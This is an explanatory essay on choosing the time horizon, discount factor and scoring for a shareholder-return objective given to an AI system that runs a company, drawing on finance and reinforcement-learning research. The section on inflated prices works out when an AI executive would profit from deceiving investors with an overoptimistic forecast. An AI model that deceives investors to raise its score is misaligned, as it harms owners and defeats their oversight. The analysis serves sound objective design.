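# Choosing the Time Horizon of a Shareholder-Return Objective for an AI Executive

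## What an AI executive is, and what its horizon means

An AI executive is an AI system that makes a company's main operating and investment decisions, while humans keep ownership and some oversight. Owners have to give the system an objective, and an obvious candidate is shareholder return, which is already used in setting the pay of human chief executives. Owners can measure that return every quarter, over several years, or up to a fixed date on which someone values the company, and a system that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another. Finance research on executive pay bears on the choice of measure, as does computer science research on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains software by rewarding it.

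### AI executives in late 2026

As of November 2026, the systems that come closest to the definition run very small businesses. The most explicit attempt is by Skyfall AI, a start-up whose founders sold the deep-learning lab Maluuba to Microsoft. In July 2026, Skyfall announced that it would buy a small software or e-commerce firm for up to $1 million, put an AI system in charge and double the firm's revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026), the system would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. Humans would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as signing the acquisition papers and filing taxes. In BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026), Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, conceded that the technology cannot replicate some human skills, such as handling relationships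 inside a business.

Skyfall AI announced the first results in a press release on 9 November 2026. Its system, Steve, is a network of specialist AI agents that has run two acquired businesses for just over two months and a third for a week. Skyfall claims that monthly revenue at the first business has grown 2.3 times over the last quarter, and that revenue at the second has stabilised after five years of decline. It considers the third too new to report on. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the same growth at the first business as 127.7%, and adds that revenue at the second is still 3% below its level at purchase. All these figures come from Skyfall and cover one quarter at most, and revenue growth leaves out whatever Skyfall spent to get it.

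The November arrangement leaves more to humans than the July plan did. A human owner sets the direction and makes what Skyfall calls business-critical decisions. Before each action, a policy engine checks the type of decision, the spending and the effect on customers against rules, most importantly the owner's. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. In Skyfall's example, refunds of up to $30 could go through automatically, and larger ones would wait for the owner. An owner who sets a low spending limit keeps the decisions about large investments, which tend to take longest to pay off. So Steve fits the definition of an AI executive fairly well for daily operations but only partly for investment.

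Andon Labs, which started with an AI-run vending machine in the offices of the AI company Anthropic, now has agents running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Luna, the shop's agent, as in effect the shop's chief executive, choosing its products and prices. Luna's answers in an interview with Sherwood News include the phrase "de facto CEO" and mention human advisers at Andon Labs. A language model's description of its own role is weak evidence, but this one matches the press accounts.

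The simpler these businesses are, the better they tend to run. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that the vending machine goes best and that the café and shop, which deal with contractors and city regulators, are messier. When about 25 Fortune journalists gave another Andon agent a purchasing job, it lost track of several orders under the load and bought everything the night before the event. Petersson guesses that a company like Walmart is perhaps two years from being run this way, but this is a vendor's forecast.

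Earlier "AI CEOs" were different. The Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft appointed a virtual executive called Tang Yu, and the drinks company Dictador appointed a humanoid robot called Mika. PYMNTS reports that both helped with decisions, while human executives still made the major ones. In The Business Times' *Will companies ever be run by an AI CEO?*, two organisation scholars say such appointments are probably publicity stunts.

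The ambition does extend to large companies. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not "the first big company run by an AI CEO" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He confirmed that he meant the whole company, not only parts of it. He said a division run 85% by AIs was a "small single-digit number of years" away, but gave no date for the whole company. He expected people's comfort with the idea to lag well behind the quality of the AI's decisions.

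### Total shareholder return

Skyfall set its target in revenue. Revenue can double while a company becomes worth less, for instance if the advertising that brings in new customers costs more than they will ever pay. Shareholders in a listed company have a more direct measure in total shareholder return (TSR), which is the change in the share price over a period plus the dividends paid, divided by the starting price. A share that begins the year at $50, pays a dividend of $1 and ends the year at $54 has a TSR of (4 + 1) / 50, or 10%.

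United States disclosure rules use nearly the same formula. According to Morrison Foerster's *2023 Guide to REIT Executive Compensation* (2023), Item 201(e) of Regulation S-K, which covers the share-performance graph in annual reports, assumes that shareholders reinvest their dividends. If the $1 dividend arrives when the share price is $52, it buys about 0.019 of another share, and the return is 10.08%. The difference is trivial over one year but may not be over ten years of dividends.

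Returns compound, so a fall of 10% in one quarter and a rise of 20% in the next leave the shareholder 8% ahead rather than 10%, since 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. Investors set the closing price partly by what they expect the company to earn later, so even a three-month TSR reflects some judgement about distant years. The case for or against quarterly scoring depends heavily on how good that judgement is.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

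In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that observes a situation and takes an action. Its policy is the rule that determines its action from what it observes. If the agent is a neural network, its numerical weights encode the policy. (Skyfall's policy engine is a set of permissions, not a policy in this sense.) A reward is a number that the agent's designers assign to what happens. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and rewards after the finish do not count. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over an episode.

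A value function estimates the total future reward expected from a given situation. Two companies that each returned 3% last quarter earned the same reward for that quarter. But if one has a full order book and the other's largest customer has just given notice, a good value function assigns the first a much higher value.

Designers often make later rewards count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is the weight between 0 and 1 on a reward one step later relative to a reward now, so the agent's training target becomes

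r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. A common shorthand for how far ahead consequences still noticeably affect the agent's choices is the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) steps. With γ at 0.9 that is 10 steps, and with γ at 0.99 it is 100.

### Four lengths of time that share one name

People use "horizon" for at least four different lengths of time, so a board and a developer can agree on a "ten-year horizon" while meaning different things.

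One is the decision interval, or how often the agent acts. PYMNTS quotes Pasupalak telling a reporter that a chief executive makes "hundreds of decisions every week". Another is the scoring period, the time over which someone measures return to produce one reward. A third is the weight on later rewards, which γ and the length of the episode together determine. The last is the delay before anyone knows how a decision turned out.

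Suppose an AI executive runs a listed maker of industrial pumps. It revises prices, orders and hiring every week. The board computes TSR every quarter, so each score covers 13 rounds of decisions. The main shareholder is a pension fund that cares about the company's worth in ten years. In its first year, the AI commits the company to a new plant that will open in year three and earn back its cost in year eight. Here the decision interval is a week, the scoring period is a quarter, the owners' concern is ten years, and the delay on the plant decision is about eight years. The board could change any one of these four without changing the others.

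Quarterly scores do not by themselves make a system short-sighted. Let the reward for each quarter be the logarithm of (1 + TSR). Logarithms turn compounding into addition, so forty quarterly rewards sum exactly to the logarithm of the ten-year return. An agent trained on a ten-year episode with γ equal to 1 therefore has the same target whether it receives the reward in forty parts or all at once. This equality fails if γ is below 1 or the episode ends after a single quarter. The agent can then earn more reward through short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to improve results within the scoring period. Short-termism can also arise if training captures the quick effects of a decision but misses the slow ones.

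The discount factor applies per step, and the developer chooses the length of a step, so the board needs to know both γ and the step length to work out the horizon in calendar time. With γ at 0.99 and quarterly steps, the effective horizon is 100 quarters, or 25 years. With the same γ and weekly steps, it is 100 weeks, or a little under two years. The pension fund's ten years are 520 weekly steps, so a reward at that distance would count for about 0.5% of its undiscounted value (0.99^520 ≈ 0.005).

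Delay is the hardest of the four to shorten. The board knows a quarter's TSR when the market closes on its last day, so the score comes about thirteen weeks after a decision made in the first week and a few days after one made in the last. But the plant's profits reach the share price over many quarters, mixed with the effects of thousands of other choices and of events outside the company. Working out which earlier decisions caused a later result is called credit assignment. While they wait, boards may rely on a surrogate measure, an early, observable quantity that helps predict the result. Human pay contracts deal with the delay through vesting, which gives the executive ownership of granted shares only after a set time or once a condition is met, and through clawback, which takes back pay when later evidence shows that the executive did not earn it.

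### Where an objective enters the system

An AI executive's objective and its time horizon can come from three sources: the reward developers use in training, the written instruction at deployment, and the rule owners use to decide whether to keep or replace the system. These sources may set different objectives or horizons.

The training reward changes the system's weights. If developers train a system on simulated companies that run for a year, each episode is one simulated year, and training doesn't penalise a policy that leaves the company ruined the next day unless the final score includes a value for what remains. Skyfall worked with a simulation, a theme-park game, before it bought real firms. Stanciuc reports that human players did several times better in the game than the leading language-model agents.

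The effect of a written instruction depends on what the model has already learned about following instructions. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a start-up's experiment with such an instruction. The company gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a live iPhone app, a computer and $350, with the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." After 24 hours the balance was $250.50, the app had gone from 61 users to 66, and there was no new revenue. A single run is thin evidence about the model's ability, but it is more useful as an example of an objective. The word "now" sets a rough horizon and the experimenters' 24-hour limit sets another, but the prompt doesn't specify whether a customer lost next month should count against growth today.

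The owners' rule works by selection, even if none of the systems learn. Suppose several companies run different AI executives and each board replaces its system after two poor quarters. After a few years, the remaining systems will tend to be those whose policies produce good early quarters, whatever their developers trained them on. Our pump maker's system could be trained on a ten-year reward and instructed in writing to build for the decade, and still be replaced while the plant is under construction. If the system reads documents that contain the replacement rule, the rule may also affect its decisions directly.

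A deployed model with fixed weights does not learn from next year's return unless someone retrains it. It can read the figure in a report and choose differently as a result, but it does so with the policy it already had. An owner who tells such a model that its score will be ten-year TSR is giving it an instruction, and the effect depends on how the model responds to instructions. These routes are easy to confuse because everyday talk of "rewarding" a chief executive suggests that the reward teaches something.

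Skyfall AI describes a loop in which Steve compares results with its forecasts and then updates its own code, skills, agent set-up, tests and a model of the business written in code. The list doesn't include the weights of the underlying language models, but the system can still change in response to results. In one of Skyfall's examples, Steve tried several versions of its customer emails and rewrote its instructions to follow the ones that did best. Responses to an email can arrive within days, so a loop of this kind could make many such updates before the first annual result comes in. This may pull the system towards quick outcomes even where the owner's stated goal is distant. That is an inference from the design, and Skyfall reports no such drift.

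### The three candidate scores

Terminal value is the value assigned to a company at the end of the scored period to represent everything after it. It can come from a market price, an actual sale or an appraisal. The table shows the candidate horizons over ten years, using five years as the example of a multi-year period.

| Candidate | What one score measures | Scores in ten years | What stands for later years |
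| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly return | TSR over three months | 40 | The share price at the end of the quarter |
| Multi-year return | TSR over five years | 2, or more if the periods overlap | The share price at the end of the fifth year |
| Value at an end date | The company's worth on a fixed date, plus any dividends paid before it | 1 | The terminal value on that date |

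## Deciding how much later returns should count

Before choosing among these scores, a board can list the company's main decisions and when each one pays off. The pump maker's list might look like this (the timings are invented).

| Decision | First effect on cash | Full result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly price changes | Within days | A few quarters, as customers stay or leave |
| Hiring a sales team | Wages at once | One to two years |
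| Cutting customer support | Savings within a quarter | About five years |
| Research on a new pump | Costs for a year | About ten years |
| The new plant | Costs until it opens in year three | Well after year eight, when it has earned back its cost |

Suppose the cut to customer support, Project A, brings in $3m in quarter 1 and then loses $0.5m a quarter in quarters 5 to 20, as badly served customers leave. The research, Project B, costs $1.5m a quarter for a year, brings in nothing for two years, and then earns $0.6m a quarter in quarters 13 to 40. If the score counts only cash flows within the scoring period, the projects score as follows.

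| Period | Project A | Project B | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | +$3.0m | −$1.5m | Accept A, reject B |
| Three years | −$1.0m | −$6.0m | Reject both |
| Five years | −$5.0m | −$1.2m | Reject both |
| Ten years | −$5.0m | +$10.8m | Reject A, accept B |

The one-quarter score gets both decisions wrong. Three years is long enough to expose Project A, whose losses overtake its savings in quarter 11. Even five years is too short for Project B, which recovers its costs only in quarter 22. (A score based on the share price would do better than this to the extent that investors anticipate the later cash.)

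*How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper about scheduling energy storage, defines a planning horizon as long enough if nothing that happens after it could change what the planner should do now. With later cash discounted at 8% a year, a horizon ending at quarter 26 is long enough for Project B, provided the new pump never loses money afterwards. If the pump could lose money, for instance through warranty claims, the horizon has to be longer.

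### Turning a cost of capital into γ

Shareholders value a dollar today more than a dollar in year ten because they could invest today's dollar elsewhere, but the ten-year totals count the two equally. The return they could expect elsewhere at similar risk is the company's cost of capital, which finance textbooks use as the discount rate for future cash. At an example rate of 8% a year, with each quarter's cash arriving at the end of the quarter, Project A is worth about −$3.4m today and Project B about +$4.5m. The owners should still reject A and accept B, though discounting removes more than half of B's undiscounted profit.

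To give an agent the same preference, the developer converts the annual rate r into a discount factor per step. With n steps in a year,

γ = (1 + r)^(−1/n), and in the other direction r = γ^(−n) − 1.

For r = 8% and quarterly steps, γ is 1.08^(−1/4), or about 0.981, so the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is about 52 quarters, or 13 years. Cash arriving 52 quarters from now still counts at about 37% of its value, so the effective horizon isn't a cutoff.

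Small changes in γ matter a lot, as the two projects show.

| γ per quarter | Annual rate | Effective horizon | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 4.1% | 100 quarters | −$4.1m | +$7.1m |
| 0.981 | 8% | 52 quarters | −$3.4m | +$4.5m |
| 0.93 | 34% | 14 quarters | −$0.6m | −$2.1m |
| 0.9 | 52% | 10 quarters | +$0.3m | −$3.2m |

A developer might well pick a discount factor of 0.9 because it looks reasonable, but with quarterly steps it implies that shareholders demand a return of 52% a year. It leads to the same two mistakes as scoring a single quarter of cash, because the agent rejects Project B at discount rates above about 20% a year and accepts Project A above about 45%. A board can therefore get these two projects right without a precise cost of capital, though it needs one for projects that return 7% or 9%.

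Shorter steps make the error easier to make. With γ at 0.99 per trading day and 252 trading days in a year, a dollar received a year from now is worth about 8 cents today. A discount rate of 8% a year corresponds to a γ of about 0.9997 per trading day, or 0.9985 per week.

All of this applies to rewards measured in cash. If the reward is log(1 + TSR), an owner who cares about wealth at the end of year ten wants γ equal to 1, because discounting at 8% would make the agent prefer a 10% return in year one to the same return in year nine.

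### The discount that owners want and the discount used in training

The developer doesn't have to train with the owners' γ, and there is a good reason to use a lower one. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount, which defines good performance, from the planning discount, which the agent uses to work out its policy. It shows that when the agent must learn how the world works from limited data, planning with a lower γ can produce a policy that scores better under the owners' higher γ.

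Raising the discount factor γ increases the risk of overfitting, which means mistaking noise in the data for a pattern. When γ is 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward and uses no forecasts, so a wrong forecast can't mislead it. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, and it becomes more likely that one of them looks best only by luck. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for fixed rewards, the set of policies that could be optimal never shrinks as γ rises.

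They also put a ceiling on the loss from planning with γ when the owners' discount is γₒ. With probability at least 1 − p, the loss is no more than

[1/(1−γₒ) − 1/(1−γ)] · R + [2R/(1−γ)²] · √( ln(2SAΠ/p) / 2n ).

Here R is the largest possible reward in one step, S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation. The formula assumes that rewards are never negative and that the agent already knows them, so it only has to learn what each action leads to.

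The first part, the loss from short-sightedness, equals the gap between the two effective horizons multiplied by R, the best quarterly reward. With γ at 0.981 for the owners and 0.9 in training, the gap is about 42 quarters, so the owners lose 42 times R in the worst case. The second part, the loss from bad data, contains the factor 1/(1−γ)², which is about 2,750 at 0.981 and 100 at 0.9. Lowering γ therefore cuts this part by a factor of at least 27. More data also shrinks the second part, by raising n, but doesn't change the first.

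Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 small random problems with ten situations and two actions each, and an evaluation discount of 0.99. The agent learned from between 5 and 50 short runs. The best planning discount averaged no more than about 0.65, and it rose with the number of runs. In a larger game-like problem, where the agent sampled possible futures instead of learning from records, a medium planning depth beat both shallow and deep planning.

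Later work has mostly refined this result. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) show in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* that, for several common learning methods, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term to what the algorithm minimises. How much lowering γ helps depends on the amount of data, which situations the data cover, and how quickly the influence of the starting state fades. *POMRL* (2022), which studies agents that learn a series of related tasks, again finds that the best planning horizon lengthens as samples per task increase from 5 to 50.

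*HaM-World* (2026) tested agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It changed how far ahead the planner looked without retraining anything, and found that looking further was "not uniformly better" because prediction errors compound. The planner starts again from a real observation at every step, so it needs accurate predictions for only about 3 to 12 steps. An AI executive that revises its prices every week could benefit in the same way. Re-planning helps less with Project B. The executive can stop the research after two bad quarters, but the decision to start it depends on a forecast of sales more than three years away.

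*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) separates the two horizons more cleanly. It defines an effective planning horizon as the length beyond which more information about the future adds no profit, assuming perfect information. This is a different sense of the term from 1/(1−γ). The paper treats the best horizon under uncertainty as a separate quantity. A board can estimate the perfect-information horizon from its list of decisions. The best horizon under uncertainty depends on forecast quality, and the developer has to find it by testing.

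For the pump maker, training at 0.9 would mean accepting a project that destroys $3.4m and turning down one worth $4.5m, a difference of $7.9m. Less noise might still justify that loss across thousands of small decisions. But a company produces only four quarterly results a year and may finish a handful of research projects in a decade, so it has the least data on the decisions with the longest delays. A developer who follows the 2015 result mechanically will therefore shorten the horizon most for these decisions, where a short horizon can do the owners the most harm.

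One way to limit the damage is to choose the planning discount by cross-validation, as Jiang and colleagues do. They fit on part of the data and test each candidate on the rest, always scoring with the evaluation discount. In their experiments this came close to the best fixed γ at every data size. They warn that a small test set can make short-sighted policies look better than they are, because it contains too little of the randomness in the real process. The equivalence that Amit and colleagues found suggests another option, which is to keep γ at 0.981 and control overfitting with some other penalty. Whether that works for a company is an open question. In either case, the board should ask for both the planning and evaluation discounts, because it can't tell from the planning discount alone what the system is supposed to achieve.

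### Undiscounted episodes in language models

Current language models complicate this, because developers often train them with no discount. In openly documented methods, each token (a word or part of a word) the model writes is one step, and the reward arrives when the answer or task is finished. γ is usually 1. Leading companies publish few details of their training, so their practice may differ.

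Not discounting rewards per token makes sense for long answers. With γ at 0.99 per token, a reward at the end of a 2,000-token answer would count for about two billionths of its value at the first token, and the model would learn almost nothing about how to begin. Discounting per token would also penalise a model for thinking at length, even though the length of its thinking has nothing to do with shareholders' impatience.

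Even with γ set to 1, nothing that happens after the episode ends affects the reward, so this setting does not make the model consider a company's long-term future. If the episode is one simulated year and the reward is the cash earned, Project A scores +$3m and Project B −$6m, so training pushes the model towards A.

The developer can avoid this by discounting according to the calendar of the simulated company. The simulation runs for ten years, the scoring program discounts each quarter's cash at 8% a year, and the model receives the total as a single reward at the end, with γ per token still at 1. The owners' discount is then part of the reward itself, and the number of tokens the model spends on a decision doesn't affect it. (Ending the simulation at random can produce the same average weighting, since a constant chance of stopping works like a discount.)

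### Plans that reverse themselves

With a fixed γ per step, delaying a whole project multiplies the present value of every part by the same factor. A project worth starting today is therefore also worth planning for two years from now, and the agent will not change its mind merely because the date has come closer.

People often do. Economists describe much human behaviour with hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls quickly over short delays and slowly over long ones. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, use the standard form, in which an amount x after a delay d is worth

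x / (1 + kd),

where a larger k means more impatience. Take k as 0.2 per quarter and apply it to Project B. Viewed two years before its start date, the project is worth about +$0.3m, so the executive puts it in the plan. One year before the start it is worth −$0.1m. On the start date it is worth −$1.2m and the executive cancels it. The forecasts are the same throughout. From two years away, the early costs and the later income look almost equally distant, but on the start date the costs are close and the income is still years off.

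Another version puts the whole effect into one step. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, write it as

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where u₀ is the benefit now, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is a single extra markdown on everything that isn't immediate. With β equal to 1 this is ordinary discounting. With β below 1 the person always means to be patient starting from the next period.

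Such reversals cost a company more than steady impatience would. An executive that never starts Project B forgoes $4.5m, while one that plans it, hires researchers and then cancels forgoes the same $4.5m and also wastes what it spent on preparation. A board reading the plan would see no warning, because the executive intends to follow the plan when writing it.

### The time preferences of language models

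If an AI executive is built on a language model and nobody states a discount rate, the model will apply its own weighting to later returns. Researchers have measured this weighting by having models choose between money now and more money later.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic discount curve fitted GPT-4o's choices closely, and better than a constant-rate curve did. As models got larger, the hyperbolic fit improved and the constant-rate fit got worse. They interpret this as a sign that larger models put considerable weight on the future. But hyperbolic discounting also leads to reversed plans, which is a drawback in an executive.

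*EconEvals* (2025) has the most useful figures for a board. It asked 16 models to choose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices.

| Model | Implied annual rate |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% |
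| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% |

An executive using any of the 16 discount rates would reject Project A and accept Project B. But 14 of the rates are below 8%, so most of these models would discount later returns too little for a company whose owners want 8%. GPT-5, at 4.9%, would approve a project that returns 6%, which would leave those owners worse off than if they had earned 8% elsewhere.

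Most of the models were fairly consistent, and the newer ones more so. In another test, on six models, the researchers put 36 different names for the user into the prompt. The choice of model accounted for about 98% of the variation in the implied rates, and the names had no significant effect. When the prompt stated an annual rate, 15 models followed it with accuracy between 0.94 and 1.00. This is the best evidence that a board can write the rate into the instructions. But the questions stated both sums and the delay. In a real company the executive would have to estimate these, and an error there could matter more than the rate.

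Other studies disagree about how steeply models discount and how consistently they do so. Ross and colleagues found in 2024 that every model they tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found discount rates 3 to 8 times lower in models than in a human comparison group. Even these models were impatient by a shareholder's standards. The study's questionnaire conventionally measures delay in days. On that scale, a dollar six months away is worth about 30 cents to the human group, 56 to 77 cents to the models, and 96 cents to an owner who discounts at 8% a year. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion parameters more impatient and one with 8 billion more patient.

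*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts doubt on whether some models have a discount rate at all. Under any sensible discounting, a model would be less willing to wait when the delay is longer and more willing when the premium is larger. Most models in the paper's tests, including several trained to reason at length, did not show this pattern. Those it names as having weak patterns include small models such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, which may explain part of the difference from *EconEvals*.

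Erdem and Ashok asked seven models how much money in one year, and in ten years, would be as good as $100 today. The median answers were $105 and $259, so the implied annual rate rises with delay, from 5% over one year to 10% over ten. This is the reverse of the hyperbolic pattern. In their combined data, which are mostly answers from people in 53 countries, the medians were $200 and $1,000, so the rate falls from 100% to 26%, as it usually does for people. They also report that several models had a δ above 1, meaning that they valued later money more than earlier money. This seems inconsistent with their table, where no model's median was above $110 for one year or below $150 for ten. With those medians, their formula puts δ below 1 for every model.

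The disagreement may arise partly because models sometimes imitate how a person would answer. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a chatbot's explanation of its choices in such a test. The chatbot denies having any preferences, identifies the question as a standard experiment on impatience, and describes picking a switching point typical of human subjects. If this account is even partly right, the wording of a test could change the result a good deal, and a model might discount differently when managing money than when filling in a questionnaire.

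Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models respect a deadline, which is closer to the situation an executive faces. Models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. With a deadline, Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, and its answer depended largely on the order of the options. Of 30 models, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose correctly in 95% to 100% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so using a crude rule that failed at longer horizons. An owner who tells a weaker model that the company will be valued in three years can't assume that the date will affect its choices.

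### Copying human executives

A board could train the system on the decisions of good human executives instead of choosing a discount rate itself. The system would then learn the rate implied by those decisions, which may not be the one the executives' shareholders wanted.

Nikolov, Schürhoff and Wagner (2025), in *AI in Corporate Governance*, tested a version of this idea. They trained a machine on a large set of companies' investment and financing decisions and inferred the objective that would explain those decisions. The machine learned from managers to underestimate the shadow cost of capital, which is roughly the full cost of tying up one more dollar in the business, including what that dollar could have earned elsewhere. In an abstract for a talk on the work, Schürhoff says this leads to over-investment and under-exploration.

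Suppose a company's true cost of capital is 8%, but its managers behave as if it were 5%. These rates are invented, because the abstracts give no figure for the gap. A project that costs $10m now and returns $17.9m in ten years earns 6% a year. Discounted at 5%, it appears to gain $1.0m, but at the true rate of 8% it loses $1.7m. A system that copied the managers would approve this project and every similar one.

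This fault is almost the opposite of short-termism. A board worried only about quarterly thinking could miss it, because an executive that builds too many plants looks far-sighted for years. Under-exploration, if it means trying too few untested options, could occur alongside this fault. A copied executive might then build the plant and skip Project B.

Nikolov and colleagues infer the bias from the gap between managers' decisions and the predictions of standard economic models, most of which fail to explain the data. The managers may instead know something that the models leave out. The researchers report that the bias remains after they allow for financing difficulties, intangible assets, behavioural factors and environmental and social aims. This answers part of the objection, but they can't rule out a factor that nobody has measured. Other evidence points the opposite way, since many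 companies require new projects to promise a return above the cost of capital. Stated requirements and actual decisions can differ, and either could end up in the training data.

The more cautious approach is to use records of past human decisions only for what they are good evidence about, such as what a plant costs, how long research takes and how customers respond to worse support. The discount rate should come from the owners, as an explicit number in the reward or the instructions. Nikolov and colleagues similarly propose using their measure of alignment with shareholder value to correct managers' biases. The board should test any system on projects like A and B, including some that return slightly less than the cost of capital, because even a system that wasn't trained on executives' decisions has learned from a great deal of writing by executives and economists.

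## Scoring by quarterly return

Scoring by one quarter's shareholder return can correct the errors that scoring by one quarter's cash makes on both of the pump maker's projects, because the return includes the change in the share price. If investors learn of each decision during the quarter, forecast its cash flows correctly and discount them at 8% a year, the board can judge a ten-year project correctly after 13 weeks. On these assumptions, cutting customer support (Project A) brings in $3m but takes $6.4m off the company's market value, so shareholders end the quarter $3.4m worse off. Starting the research (Project B) costs $1.5m but adds $6.1m to the market value, leaving them $4.6m better off.

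*Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes the same argument about traders. Someone who owns shares in a company that is modernising its factories doesn't have to wait for the new factories to pay off, because the next buyer will pay for them in the share price. Even short-term shareholders therefore gain from long-term investment, if prices are right. The paper then discusses ways real markets depart from this ideal, such as excess volatility, where prices move because of trades unrelated to the company's prospects.

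### The share price as a value function

A share price can serve as a value function for the dividends still to come. Reinforcement learning agents often learn by comparing one value estimate with the next. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the usual formula for the temporal-difference (TD) error of a single step, which in words is

reward + γ × (new value) − (old value).

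A positive error means that the step went better than the old estimate implied.

The equivalent for shareholders is the excess return, which is what they received in a quarter beyond the return they required. Let q be the quarterly cost of capital, about 1.94% when the annual rate is 8%. If Pₜ is the company's market value at the end of quarter t and Dₜ is the dividend, the excess return in dollars is

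Xₜ = Dₜ + Pₜ − (1 + q)Pₜ₋₁.

A company that starts a quarter worth $100m, pays out $1m and ends it worth $102m has an excess return of 1 + 102 − 101.94, or $1.06m. Multiplying Xₜ by γ = 1/(1 + q) gives γDₜ + γPₜ − Pₜ₋₁. This is a TD error with the price as the value function and γDₜ, the dividend discounted to the start of the quarter, as the reward.

In *Subjective functions* (2025), the expected TD error of an action equals its advantage, which is how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do in that situation. For a company, the baseline is what investors already expected, so an executive whom they rate highly earns no excess return for being as good as they thought. If prices are right and good and bad surprises are equally likely, a board that replaces its AI executive after two quarters of returns below the cost of capital has about a one in four chance of replacing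 even an excellent one after its first two quarters.

Now discount each quarter's excess return to the start and add up n quarters. Each closing price appears twice, once as the end of one quarter and once, with a minus sign, as the start of the next. Since γᵗ(1 + q) equals γᵗ⁻¹, the two appearances have the same weight and cancel. What remains is

γX₁ + γ²X₂ + … + γⁿXₙ = (γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γⁿDₙ) + γⁿPₙ − P₀.

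The right-hand side is the discounted dividends, plus the discounted final price, minus the starting price. The executive can't change the starting price, so maximising forty quarterly scores is the same as maximising ten years of discounted dividends plus the discounted final price. Dollar scores, like the logarithmic ones described earlier, can therefore be frequent without making the executive short-sighted. The same cancellation would work for daily scores.

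Ordinary percentage returns don't cancel when a share price falls and then recovers. A share that falls from $50 to $25 and then recovers to $50 returns −50% and then +100%, so an agent scored on the sum of the percentages gains 50 points even though shareholders gained nothing. The logarithmic reward avoids this. A score based on the whole company's value must also account for new shares. If the company raises $50m from investors, its market value rises by about $50m without any gain to the existing owners, so the board has to subtract the new money as a negative dividend.

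### When an inflated price pays

Suppose the AI executive issues an overoptimistic sales forecast, and investors overvalue the company by $10m at the end of quarter 1 and discover the error in quarter 9. The executive's score rises by $10m in quarter 1. It then falls by about $0.2m in each of quarters 2 to 8, because the owners require a return on value that doesn't exist, and by $10.2m in quarter 9. Discounted with γ at 0.981, these changes sum to zero. If the deception also cost the company money, for example through a rushed product launch to make the forecast look plausible, the net effect on the executive's score would be negative.

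The executive does profit from the deception if scoring ends at quarter 8, before the correction. It then keeps the gain from the inflated price, worth $8.6m in present value. It also profits if it discounts more steeply than the owners do. With the same quarterly scores but γ at 0.9 in training, the later losses count for less and the deception earns $4.2m. There were good statistical reasons for training with a lower γ, but a serious drawback is that the agent learns to value a false impression that lasts two years.

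A less obvious mistake is to leave out the charge for the cost of capital. Suppose the developer keeps γ at 0.981 but rewards the plain dollar return, Dₜ + Pₜ − Pₜ₋₁. The executive then gains $10m early and loses $10m later, with no charge in between, so the deception earns it $1.4m after discounting.

### Reward shaping and its conditions

Computer scientists have studied this arrangement as reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide an agent before the real ones arrive. The extra rewards can badly mislead the agent. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. A bonus that rewards rises in the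 share price without penalising falls has the same defect.

The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They assign each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and restrict the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

With this form, the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best under the original reward. The form is also provably necessary, in that any other extra reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. If the original reward is the dividend and the potential is the market value, the shaped reward is the quarterly excess return, apart from the constant factor of 1 + q.

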